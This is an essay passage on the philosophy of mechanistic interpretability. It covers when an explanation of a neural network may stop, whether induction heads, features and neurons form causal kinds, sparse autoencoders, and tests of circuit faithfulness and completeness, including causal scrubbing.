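This standard removes irrelevant details, but it may not keep an explanation from descending to ever smaller relevant ones. If the shape of the sodium channel is relevant to whether the cell fires, the forces that give it that shape seem relevant too, and so do the particles that produce those forces.

Michael Strevens, in *Depth* (2008), gives a procedure for deciding what an explanation should leave out. It starts with a detailed causal account that entails the event, then deletes details or makes them less specific for as long as the account still entails the event. The details that remain are the ones that made a difference. If a brick broke a window, the procedure removes the brick's exact weight and leaves only the fact that it was heavy enough and fast enough to break the window.

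The same can be done with the artificial neuron from earlier, which had inputs of 3 and 4, weights of 2 and −1, and a sum of 2. Why was it active at all? Any pair of weights would have made it active on those inputs if

$$3w_1 + 4w_2 > 0$$

The explanation needs only the inequality, not the specific values 2 and −1. With the second weight at −1, any first weight above 4/3 would have been enough. Explaining why the activation was exactly 2 requires a stronger condition, $3w_1 + 4w_2 = 2$. The question we choose determines where the explanation stops, so the explanation is relative to that question but not arbitrary.

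Strevens also has to limit how far an explanation can be loosened. "The network either applied a rule or had memorised the answer" may still entail the right output, and it is less specific than either alternative. To exclude such cases, he requires an explanation to be cohesive, which means it must describe a single type of causal process. This comes close to requiring a real causal kind.

### Whether a list of all the weights explains a network

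Someone might argue that neural networks already have complete explanations, because anyone can print their weights:

1. Together with the architecture, the weights determine what the network returns for every input.
2. A description that determines everything the network does leaves nothing out, so it is complete.
3. A complete description of a mechanism explains what the mechanism does.
4. Therefore the list of weights explains what the network does.

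The weights determine the outputs, and this is consistent with all three views of detail. But the weights alone are entities without activities. Adding an input and the program that multiplies and sums the weights supplies the activities and produces a trace of the whole computation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this trace the "straightforward explanation" of an output and point out that it is a formal proof that the input leads to the output. They still consider it a poor explanation in most cases, because it is neither concise nor illuminating.

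It is less clear that such a description is complete. On Railton's view, the ideal text for an output would include the trace, but also how training produced the weights and which general regularities the computation follows. By Craver and Kaplan's standard, the trace contains too much, because it doesn't separate the details that bear on why the network output C rather than A from the many that don't. For Strevens, the trace is only the starting material for an explanation.

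The three views differ most on the step from completeness to explanation. Railton's view supports the argument best, since a large and accurate part of the ideal text should explain a great deal to anyone who could take it in. Craver, Kaplan and Strevens would reject the step if "complete" only means that nothing is missing, because they think an explanation has to separate what matters from what doesn't. A defender of the list could correctly reply that the weights contain this information implicitly, since anyone can change a weight, run the network again and see what happens. But the explanation then comes from the results of those experiments, which somebody still has to run and organise. Similarly, a telephone directory sorted by surname contains the names of everyone in a particular street, but it is a poor answer to the question of who lives there.

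Neuroscientists have made a similar effort to map the brain's connections at the finest possible level of detail. Supporters expected regularities in the map to reveal how the brain produces cognitive abilities. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) quotes one critic who thinks such projects "overpromised and underdelivered". Vilas and colleagues give two reasons: circuits rarely correspond one-to-one to the steps of a cognitive process, and researchers cannot search such a large space without assumptions about what to look for.

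The comparison is only suggestive, because the human maps were never as complete as a list of weights. The small transformer that learned modular addition is a better test. Its weights were all known, but they did not reveal its method.

### "It only predicts the next token"

The opposite error is to treat a very thin description as the whole explanation. Millière and Buckner (2024) call this the redescription fallacy in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*. People commit it when they describe what a language model does as next-token prediction or matrix multiplication and think this settles a dispute about its inner mechanisms. A typical argument is that a model cannot be reasoning because it only predicts the next token.

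The premise describes the form of the output. A network returns probabilities for the next token whether it has memorised its answers or works them out, so we cannot use the premise to tell which kind of network we have.

Millière and Buckner discuss an example involving tests that psychologists use to see whether children understand that other people can have false beliefs. Michal Kosinski reported in 2023 that GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, performed about as well as nine-year-olds on these tests. Tomer Ullman then made small changes to the tests that preserved the need to reason about false beliefs, and performance fell sharply. The model may have relied on patterns from similar tests in its training data. It was predicting tokens on both versions, so saying that it predicts tokens does not explain why it did well on one and poorly on the other.

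According to Siegel and Craver, saying that a sleeping pill has a "dormitive virtue" does not explain why it helps people sleep, because it only restates what the pill does. They call a model "phenomenal" if it describes a mechanism's inputs and outputs but not its internal causes. But whether a description explains something depends on the question. In their example, someone heats a balloon with a hair dryer and it pops. The gas law, which relates pressure, volume and temperature, helps explain why the balloon popped, but not why gases expand when heated, because it only states that fact more precisely.

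Similarly, next-token prediction helps explain why training produced an induction circuit, but not how the circuit works. Saying that a model "only" predicts the next token adds the claim that nothing more sophisticated happens inside it. Both that claim and its opposite need evidence from inside the network.

"It is just matrix multiplication" fails as an explanation for a slightly different reason. Every transformer multiplies matrices, including one with random weights that produces gibberish, so this cannot explain what a trained network can do and an untrained one can't. Millière and Buckner also consider a complete mathematical description of a model useless as an explanation on its own. Such a description includes all of the internal causes, so it is not a phenomenal model in Siegel and Craver's sense, but it does not separate the causes that matter from the rest.

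### Explanation at several levels

If the trace is too detailed and "next-token prediction" is not detailed enough, researchers need an explanation in between. Vilas and colleagues think researchers often settle for too little. Many studies locate a component that affects a behaviour and treat this as a mechanistic explanation, without specifying what the component does or how the steps fit together. In one study they cite, researchers had located factual information in certain middle layers of a language model, but changing those layers did not necessarily edit the facts as expected.

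Their remedy is to explain a capacity at four levels. Three of them roughly match David Marr's, and a level of basic operations comes between algorithm and implementation. They illustrate it with the recall of facts:

| Level | What it describes | Example: "The capital of France is" |
|---|---|---|
| Computational problem | What the network does, and why it does so in its setting | Given a subject (France) and a relation (capital), return the attribute that completes the fact (Paris) |
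| Algorithm | The sequence of steps | Raise the scores of attributes linked to the subject, to the relation and to both together, combine the scores and pick the highest |
| Primitives | The basic operations and representations that carry out the steps | A memory of paired vectors, where a "key" detects a pattern and a "value" supplies associated information |
| Implementation | The parts of the network that realise the primitives | MLP blocks or attention layers |

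Suppose, for illustration, that "France" adds 3 points each to "Paris" and "baguette", while "capital" adds 3 points each to "Paris" and "Rome". "Paris" then has 6 points and the others have 3, even before any bonus for the combination of France and capital. The algorithm can therefore favor "Paris" without looking up the complete fact in any single step.

The levels constrain one another. An algorithm cannot explain a network whose architecture cannot carry it out, and a proposed algorithm suggests what to look for in the network. Vilas and colleagues find a precedent in speech research, where scientists had long known where in the brain the relevant circuits were but understood their parts much better once they had hypotheses about the steps of the computation.

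The most promising stopping point is the level of primitives. Vilas and colleagues describe primitives as building blocks without which the phenomenon cannot occur, and they want both theory and ample evidence to support any candidate. They also complain that interpretability researchers usually choose a level of abstraction arbitrarily, for instance because earlier studies used it. Many assumed that single neurons were the right units before later work suggested directions in activation space. A primitive that appears in many models and tasks would give researchers a better reason to stop at that level. Paired keys and values are a candidate, because researchers have found them in different types of transformer. But their recurrence is a reason to stop only if the examples have more in common than the description.

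Not every explanation needs all four levels. Someone who asks what a particular component is may not need to know why a chatbot's setting rewards accurate recall. Vilas and colleagues also accept that incomplete proposals, or "sketches", can be useful if they contribute to a fuller account later.

### Whether people could understand the result

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability by four requirements on its explanations:

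- **Model-level:** they concern the neural network and not the software around it.
- **Ontic:** they refer to real things. "The aether pushed the bottle, and the bottle pushed the pen off the desk" fails, because there is no aether.
- **Causal-mechanistic:** they give a continuous chain of causes. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten atoms" refers to real things but gives no steps.
- **Falsifiable:** evidence could show that they are wrong.

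This helps define the field, but it does not determine where an explanation may stop. A full trace appears to meet all four requirements. It also scores perfectly on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call explanatory faithfulness, which measures how closely an explanation's intermediate values match the network's activations at each layer. The trace gives exactly those activations.

The trace lacks brevity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think of explanations as compressions that help people understand. They suggest that an explanation's length should grow more slowly than the number of weights and should not depend on the number of inputs. A list of weights fails the first condition because doubling the number of weights doubles the list, and a collection of traces fails the second because every new input adds a trace.

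Within those limits, they believe that the right amount of detail depends on the interpreter's goals. They quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that a neural network can only be interpreted "at a given scale of precision", and add that people must also choose how to measure precision. Someone who wants guarantees about a safety-critical system needs more precision than someone who wants to steer a model roughly. This favours the relative view, though perhaps not completely, because the chosen precision determines how much detail an explanation includes but not how the network works.

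Wherever an explanation stops, it is of little use if nobody can understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore think the field's success depends on a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The strong form is that humans, given enough time and aids such as external memory, can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligent system of a suitable class. The weak form is that they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not argue that either form is true, and they leave the "suitable class" for others to define.

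The conjecture would fail if networks relied heavily on "alien concepts", which matter to a model's computation but which no explanation could make understandable to people. A network might then have a terminal explanation that no human could use, because a stopping point can be non-arbitrary without being understandable. Such a concept would be hard to distinguish from one that nobody has worked out yet. The network that learned modular addition added in an unfamiliar way, but it used Fourier transforms, which were already in mathematics textbooks.

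## Whether circuits and features form causal kinds

The second condition for a terminal explanation requires a real causal kind. If "induction head" were a label like "bought on a Tuesday", it would fail this condition, because we would not learn what a head is by calling it one. Philosophers have proposed several accounts of what makes a kind real.

### What makes a kind real

Richard Boyd developed the best-known account of causal kinds in the 1980s and 1990s, with biological species as a central example. Tigers tend to have stripes, sharp teeth and solitary habits. None of these properties is essential, since a tiger without stripes is still a tiger. The properties cluster because tigers inherit them from common ancestors, breed with one another and develop in similar ways. Boyd calls whatever keeps a cluster together a homeostatic mechanism. As long as the mechanism keeps working, a zoologist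 who has studied fifty tigers can make good predictions about the next one.

By this standard, a type of circuit is a kind if its instances share properties beyond the one researchers used to find them, and if something common to the networks, such as their architecture or training text, keeps producing those properties together.

In *Natural Kinds as Nodes in Causal Networks* (2018), Muhammad Ali Khalidi drops the requirement that a separate mechanism maintain a kind's properties. Gold is a possible counterexample to that requirement, because nothing maintains its properties in the way that breeding maintains a species. The protons in its atoms determine how the electrons are arranged, and the electrons give it its colour. For Khalidi, a kind has core properties that regularly cause a set of further properties, so it is a node in a network of causes. A feature in a neural network would qualify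 if similar causes inside the network activate it and similar effects follow.

Carl Craver's *Mechanisms and Natural Kinds* (2009) is more sceptical. People who sort things by mechanism tend to split a category if two mechanisms lie behind it and merge two categories if they share one. Jade, for example, turned out to be two minerals with different compositions. Craver objects that the mechanisms alone don't settle how to apply this rule, because investigators have to choose which mechanisms matter, how similar two mechanisms must be to count as the same type, and where one mechanism ends and the next begins. A detailed enough description of development would distinguish every tiger from every other, while a coarse enough one would apply equally to tigers and lions. Craver concludes that the boundaries between kinds depend partly on human interests, and that Boyd's account may therefore be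 unable to settle scientific disputes about kinds.

If Craver is right, even the best explanation of a circuit is relative to a chosen level of description. But experiments can still settle many questions. For example, once chemists have chosen to sort minerals by composition, testing jade's composition settles whether it is one mineral or two. For neural networks, the relevant evidence is whether a unit recurs in separately trained models, whether common causes produce it, and whether findings about some instances hold for new ones.

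### Induction heads as a test case

In the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on*, Olah says that the same features and circuits form in networks with different training data and architectures, a hypothesis researchers call universality. He finds the recurrence of circuits more remarkable than that of features. He has also compared networks to animals, which have similar anatomies.

Induction heads are probably the best evidence that circuits and features form causal kinds. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Catherine Olsson and colleagues gave 34 transformer language models a sequence of random tokens and then repeated it, so that no memorised phrase could help. They counted a head as an induction head if, during the repetition, it attended to the token that had followed the current one the first time and raised that token's logit.

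The heads had other properties that this test did not measure. They formed in a short period early in training, and in the same period the models became much better at using earlier context. The researchers measured this by comparing the error on the 500th token with the error on the 50th. One-layer models showed no such sudden improvement, which makes sense because the induction circuit spans two layers. When the researchers altered the architecture so that a single layer could do the matching, one-layer models improved in the same way. In a larger model, some heads that passed the random-token test also matched words with their translations in another language.

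This comes close to what Boyd asks for. The heads recur, the change of architecture gives some evidence about their causes, and a test on random tokens helped identify heads that did something similar on ordinary text. The translation result shows that the original description was too narrow, because these heads did more than repeat exact sequences. The evidence is weaker for large models, since much of it consists of events that coincided during training.

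Craver's worry applies here because an induction head can be built in more than one way. In the circuit described earlier, a head in the first layer marks each token with the one before it. Some models also store each token's position in the residual stream, which makes another method possible. A head at the final B finds the earlier B and copies its position, and a head in a later layer then attends to the next position. Both methods produce the same attention pattern and prediction. A chemist's approach to jade would suggest splitting them, while someone who cares only about the circuit's contribution to the output has a reason to merge them. The methods still differ as a matter of fact, since ablating the head that marks each token with its predecessor would disable only the first.

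A head that passes the test may also do unrelated work on text without repetition. In this respect "induction head" is like "predator", which names a role an animal has towards some animals and not others. Ecologists can generalise about predators, so the role may well be a causal kind, although we can't tell an animal's species just from knowing that it is a predator.

Other results suggest that general methods recur more reliably than individual parts. In 2023 Chughtai, Chan and Nanda trained small networks on a family of problems that includes modular addition. The networks used the same general method, but their representations varied with the random starting weights. In 2024 Gurnee and colleagues compared five GPT-2 models trained with different random seeds, which determine the starting weights and other random choices. Only 1 to 5 per cent of neurons consistently activated on the same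 inputs as counterparts in the other models.

### Superposition

Neurons might recur poorly because they are the wrong units, although early work in the field treated many of them as meaningful. *Zoom In*, a 2020 essay by Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues, described meaningful neurons and circuits in InceptionV1, a Google image classifier from 2014. One circuit combined curves into a circle detector, and another combined eyes, snout, fur and tongue into a dog-head detector. A companion article, *Curve Detectors*, reported that a family of neurons detected curves in every orientation and had no meaningful secondary function. It examined weak activations as well as strong ones, and concluded that any second function would have to be rare.

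However, InceptionV1 also contained a neuron that responded to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation for such neurons was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Two neurons, for example, can hold three features if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

1. When only feature A is active, with strength 1, a reading along A's direction gives 1.
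2. A reading along B or C gives −0.5, which the network can turn into zero, so A causes no false alarm.
3. When A and B are both active, each reads only 0.5, because each partly cancels the other.

The arrangement works well if features are rarely active together. It also means that at least one neuron must respond to several features, and which features share a neuron can be almost arbitrary.

Superposition is meant to explain observed polysemanticity, which can also have other causes. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the two. A discussion under that post gives the example of a neuron that tracks entropy, a physical measure of disorder. The neuron activates more when a system gets warmer or when two separate gases mix. An observer who had never heard of entropy might think the neuron was responding to unrelated things.

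### Features from sparse autoencoders

If features overlap, researchers need a way to separate them. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, smaller network that they train on the activations of the first. It converts an activation vector $x$ into a long list of numbers $f$, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the vector from that list:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}f + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

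ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each entry in $f$, called a latent, has its own direction, and the rebuilt vector $\hat{x}$ is a weighted sum of these directions plus a constant. A common version of training minimises

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i$$

so the SAE has to rebuild the activations accurately while it keeps the total of the latents low. Researchers then look at what activates each latent and give it a label. They choose the number of latents, known as the dictionary size, in advance.

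SAEs can find features that a study of single neurons misses. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied SAEs to the model's early layers and found curve detectors that filled gaps in the known family. The SAEs also split some polysemantic neurons into parts with more uniform meanings. The new detectors are good evidence that curve detectors form a kind, because the known family had already given researchers a reason to expect them.

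But the penalty in the training formula can itself create features. Suppose a network represents "blue" and "square" as two directions of length 1 at right angles. An SAE can rebuild the activation for a blue square with two latents at 1 each, for a penalty of $2\lambda$. A single "blue square" latent that points halfway between them needs a value of $\sqrt{2}$, for a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. An SAE with spare latents can therefore reduce its penalty by adding the combined latent, even if the network does no computation specific to blue squares.

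Leask, Bussmann and colleagues tested whether some dictionary size gives the right units in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025). By canonical they meant a unique and complete list of features that do not break down any further. They trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and ran two tests:

- They inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some reduced the smaller SAE's error, so they carried information that it lacked. The smaller dictionaries were therefore incomplete.
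- They trained another SAE on the directions of 49,152 latents from a large SAE. It described each direction with about four of its own 2,304 latents and accounted for about 55 per cent of the variation. An "Einstein" latent, for instance, broke down into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The latents in the large dictionary were therefore not basic units.

So small dictionaries omit features, and large ones contain compound features. The breakdown of "Einstein" shows that larger dictionaries do not simply converge on indivisible features. It does not by itself show that the network represents Einstein by combining those parts, because the second SAE also has a penalty that favours some descriptions over others.

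The random seed, like dictionary size, is an arbitrary choice that affects which features an SAE learns. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained SAEs on the same activations, changing only the random seed. They report that SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared only about 30 per cent of their features across seeds. They found the same problem in three language models. SAEs with the type of penalty shown above were more stable than a popular newer design that keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating the features as a useful way of dividing up the activations, not as a list of what the model really uses.

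These results count more against SAEs as instruments than against features as kinds. The language model stayed the same when the seed changed, so the disagreement came from the method. The 30 per cent of features that recur might be the best candidates for real kinds, but recurrence between SAEs can also come from the data. Researchers have trained SAEs on transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing, and found that the usual summary scores often cannot show whether a feature comes from learned computation. Evidence of what activates a feature and how it affects later layers would make a better case that it is a real kind, as Khalidi's account suggests.

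Separate directions may also not be the right kind of unit. According to Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks*, models represent the days of the week and the months as loops, and the years of history along smooth curves. An SAE has to cover a curve with a number of separate directions, and there is no reason to prefer one number of directions to another when the curve is smooth. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* questions the assumption that a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe a model.

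### The return to neurons

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had worked on *Zoom In* and was by then at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the field had been wrong to abandon neurons. His essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* proposes as a working hypothesis that most neurons have a single intelligible function, and that superposition was the wrong explanation for the well-known exceptions.

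He begins with the cat and car neuron, which he now describes as a detector of V shapes. A cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle both have that shape. The neuron also responds to fox faces, the corners of pool tables and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes inhibit it. A 30 October revision added that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, which share the V shape, according to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*.

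The new label is better for prediction than the old one, because someone who knew only "cats and cars" would not have expected the pool table. It is less clear that the neuron detects only the V shape. If a plain V on a white background activated it weakly, while a blunt-faced cat activated it strongly, the neuron would be detecting something about cats as well.

Cammarata also re-examines the circuit that introduced superposition to many readers, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons. He and Olah had assumed that later neurons recovered the car from that combination. He now says that no later neuron uses it, and that he knows of no other published circuit with the right form. When he trained a version of InceptionV1 with newer architectural improvements but the same size and data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, compared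 with almost none in the original. Smaller versions had broader neurons, such as one for many types of car where a larger network had several for specific types, but they did not mix unrelated things.

Cammarata's main evidence for language models is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. A neuron's activation in such models can be strongly positive or strongly negative, so he counts each sign as a separate "pole". He estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent.

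Cammarata acknowledges that the criterion for "one main job" is loose. The percentage depends on how weak an activation has to be before he ignores it, and on what he counts as one thing. One neuron, for instance, responds to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and steam engines. Related idioms in two languages could count as one job or two. He says the exact figure matters less than why several things share a neuron.

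His answer is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron grows offshoots during training much as a branch grows smaller branches. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". This gives the neuron's activations a common history, rather like the common descent of a species, but little else in common. Someone who knew about "iy" and "diy" could perhaps guess the next step, but someone who knew only about "iy" could not.

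### Objections and later evidence

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that he thinks Cammarata's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose and that several of the examples still look polysemantic.

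The share of neurons counted as interpretable depends heavily on the definition. In 2023 a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7 per cent of neurons in GPT-2 XL interpretable. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he now estimates, from a random sample of 500, that about 70 per cent have one main meaning. Sampling error would account for only about four percentage points either way. The model is the same, so nearly all of the change must come from better tools or a different standard, but the two figures alone do not show how much comes from each. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, similarly warns that the 1.7 and 90 per cent figures are not directly comparable.

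Other researchers can get quite different counts. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses AI agents to break down the texts that activate a neuron into separate conditions and group these by meaning. In one configuration, on a layer of Llama-3.1-8B, it found about five groups per neuron. This may not contradict Cammarata, who might count five related groups as one job with offshoots. But if both descriptions are fair, the number of jobs depends partly on how researchers choose to separate one job from another, as Craver would expect.

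In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) reduced this dependence on judgement. They concede that whether a neuron has one meaning can depend on what people count as one concept. They therefore grouped a neuron's activations by computational role into "modes", tracing which earlier neurons drove each activation and which later neurons used it. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, most neurons had either a single mode or one mode whose effects far outweighed those of the others, but some neurons were genuinely polysemantic.

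This is much closer to Khalidi's idea of a kind than a comparison of topics would be, because it sorts activations by their causes and effects. Tigges and colleagues also tested whether written descriptions of neurons supported predictions:

- Given a description, a judge model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy.
- Simulated activations, for the range in which a neuron fires strongly, recovered 73 per cent of the recoverable damage from ablating it.
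- AI agents could use a description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The last result is perhaps the most impressive, since it goes beyond the examples that the description came from. Random text is an easier test, because a description that says "Colorado" could do well on it even if the neuron also responded to Utah.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what each neuron adds to the residual stream. They found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates for two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking tool and the author of the fourth Gospel. It adds "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and John the evangelist. An existing automatic description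 of what activates the neuron did not mention John.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, the same researchers chose neurons using descriptions of what activates them and what they add to the output, then used those neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searches by keyword or similarity, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. So the descriptions carried over to a new task, though imperfectly.

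Nobody has yet shown that the results of the companion paper hold for language models in general. A pseudonymous researcher, inneratom-ai (2026), repeated one part of it on 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. Tigges and colleagues had found that, leaving aside one component that is always active, they could remove the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations with only a 2.9 per cent rise in the model's error. With the same limit on error, the largest Gemma 3 model needed 21.5 per cent of its neurons for each token, against 37.9 per cent for the smallest, but this was still about twenty times as many neurons. The result shows that individually clear neurons can still add up to a computation that is hard to follow, though it does not show that any neuron has several functions.

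### Whether a label states what a neuron is

In the debate about neurons, researchers who say that curve detectors form a kind are grouping neurons, whereas Cammarata, who says that a neuron has one main job, is grouping the occasions on which that one neuron fires. His audit could be right about nearly every neuron in Qwen3-32B even if none of them had a counterpart in another model. Researchers could then say what each neuron does, but they would have to repeat the work for every new network.

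A label that fits most of the occasions when a neuron fires may not explain why they belong together. "Large striped cat" describes nearly every tiger, but it doesn't define what a tiger is, and it wrongly excludes an albino without stripes. Boyd's account includes the albino because the same ancestry and development explain both the usual stripes and their absence. Similarly, exceptions to a neuron's label are harmless if the mechanism behind the neuron's main function also explains them, but they are a more serious problem if they come from a separate mechanism with its own effects.

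Suppose a neuron fires strongly on 10,000 tokens and its label fits 9,700 of them. The other 300 might be near misses, as when a V-shaped flame activates a detector for pointed faces. Or they might be a rare second mode, like the one Tigges and colleagues found in a Colorado neuron that occasionally fires on text about tornadoes. The label fits 97 per cent of the tokens in either case, so telling the cases apart requires tracing what drives the neuron on the other 300 and what later layers do with its output.

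Nanda's other objection would apply even to a label without exceptions. He doubts that anyone can guarantee a complete picture from single neurons, since a neuron for pointed objects might mean something quite different in combination with a neuron for socks. The password-cracker neuron is a small example. The label "adds John" is true on both occasions, but it does not explain what made the name necessary, which is different each time.

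## Whether a circuit leaves anything out

An explanation can label every part it lists correctly and still leave parts out. Under the third condition, a terminal explanation includes everything that makes a difference. This is hard to check for a circuit, because some components do little in a normal run and take over only when others fail. Circuit researchers have tests that detect such omissions, but the results depend on how they remove components.

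### Three tests and a backup

The standard tests come from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). Let $M$ be a network, $C$ a circuit in it and $F$ the average score on some behaviour. $F(M)$ is the network's score, and $F(C)$ is the score of the circuit run by itself, with everything outside it ablated.

Faithfulness compares the two scores. A faithful circuit has a small value of

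$$|F(M)-F(C)|$$

Circuit completeness compares them again after the same damage to both. Researchers remove a set of parts $K$ from the circuit and from the network, and for every possible $K$ inside the circuit they want a small value of

$$|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|$$

Minimality is about superfluous parts. A part $v$ earns its place in the circuit if there is some set $K$ of other parts for which removing $v$ as well makes a large difference:

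$$|F(C\setminus(K\cup\{v\}))-F(C\setminus K)|$$

A network with two parts shows why faithfulness is not enough. Part A copies the input. Part B copies the input only when A is silent. The output is A + B, and removing a part sets it to zero. On an input of 1, A gives 1, B gives 0 and the output is 1. Someone who proposes A alone as the circuit gets these outputs:

| Removed from both | Network | Circuit {A} |
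|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 |
| A | 1 | 0 |

The circuit is perfectly faithful, since it and the full network both score 1. But when A is removed from both, B takes over in the network, which still scores 1, while the circuit scores 0. This difference of 1 is as large as the behaviour itself, so the circuit is incomplete.

The circuit {A, B} is complete. It is also minimal, but only because the definition allows a choice of $K$. Removing either part alone changes nothing, so a researcher who ablated one part at a time would conclude that neither matters. But if A is already gone, removing B lowers the output from 1 to 0.

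Two branches, A and B, behave like an OR gate if either is enough to produce the output, and like an AND gate if both are needed. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) compares the two cases using a version of completeness that measures how badly the network does without the circuit. If a circuit includes only one branch of an OR gate, the other branch keeps working after the circuit is removed, which reveals the omission. If it includes only one branch of an AND gate, removing that branch is enough to destroy the output, so the measure doesn't detect that the other is missing. Faithfulness should reveal this omission, because one branch cannot turn on an AND gate by itself.

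### The circuit for indirect objects

Wang and colleagues developed their tests on GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model with 144 attention heads. The task was to complete a sentence that names two people and then names one of them again. In one prompt, Mary and John go to a store, and the text breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. On 100,000 such prompts, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the other name 99.3 per cent of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. Researchers still use the task as a test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only about 80 per cent for the model, probably because it counts an answer as right only if the correct name has the highest logit of any token.

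The circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. Its main path has three steps:

1. Duplicate token heads respond to the second "John" and pass on the position of the first.
2. S-inhibition heads carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it turns later heads away from "John".
3. Name mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

Induction heads and the heads that feed them also help signal that "John" has occurred before. Negative name mover heads do the opposite of name movers and lower the logit of the right answer.

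Wang and colleagues found the remaining group unexpectedly, when they ablated all the name mover heads at once. The right name's lead fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads took over. They added the eight most influential of these to the circuit as backup name mover heads. Before the ablation, four had behaved much like name movers, while the rest had done other things, such as copying both names equally. Wang and colleagues suspect that the backups result from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network.

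The circuit's score differed from the model's by 0.46, so it recovered 87 per cent of the lead of 3.56. Tests that removed random sets of heads or whole groups suggested good completeness. But a deliberate search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal opened a gap of up to 3.09 between circuit and model, nearly as large as the original lead. These sets mixed heads from several groups, and nobody could say what they had in common. In the minimality test, every head made a difference of at least 1 per cent for some choice of $K$.

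A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads was more faithful than the full circuit, and its performance differed from the model's by only 0.1. Yet the simpler circuit was easier to prove incomplete. Adding parts that the model uses can therefore make a circuit less faithful, especially if some of those parts make the right answer less likely.

The list of 26 heads also deliberately omits the MLP blocks, although the model could not do the task without the ones after the first layer. Wang and colleagues left all the MLP blocks running throughout. They explained how attention heads route the names, but not what the MLP blocks contribute.

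### Causal scrubbing

All three tests treat a circuit as a list of parts. Redwood Research's 2022 post *Causal Scrubbing* describes a method in which researchers must also state what each part represents. They then swap activations between inputs in every way that should not hurt the model's performance if they are right.

In the post's example, a network receives three numbers and decides whether the first or the second is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second and part D combines the results, while part C and the third number don't matter. The test goes like this:

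1. Pick a random input, such as (5, 6, 7), and work backwards from the output.
2. For A, find another input on which A should give the same result. (8, 0, 4) will do, because 8 is also greater than 3.
3. Give A the first number of that input, but take its second and third numbers from a random input, since A should ignore them.
4. Do the same for B, using an input whose second number is greater than 3.
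5. Replace C's activation with the one it has on a random input.
6. Compute the output from this mixture, repeat the process many times, and compare the average score with the network's normal score.

The procedure scrambles whatever the hypothesis leaves out. If A depended on the third number and the hypothesis omitted this, step 3 would change A's activation and the score would probably fall.

When researchers say that part of a network doesn't matter, they usually mean that it carries no information relevant to the task, not that the network would work equally well without it. Redwood Research therefore replaces the part's activations with activations from other inputs rather than with zeros or averages.

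The method can't rule out every false hypothesis, as Redwood Research accepts. It checks only whether a part sorts inputs into the right groups, and "greater than 3" and "not greater than 3" produce the same two groups. A researcher who had A's meaning backwards, and adjusted D's meaning to match, would get the same score as one who had both right.

The circuit {A} in the backup example would also pass causal scrubbing. Suppose the possible inputs are 0 and 1. B then gives 0 in every normal run, either because A is active or because the input B copies is 0. Swapping B's activation between runs replaces 0 with 0, so the output doesn't change.

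{A} explains every output of the undamaged network, so a relative explanation of those outputs doesn't need to include B. But a terminal account of the network would have to include the connection that makes B take over, because that connection is part of how the network is built.

### How the score depends on the ablation

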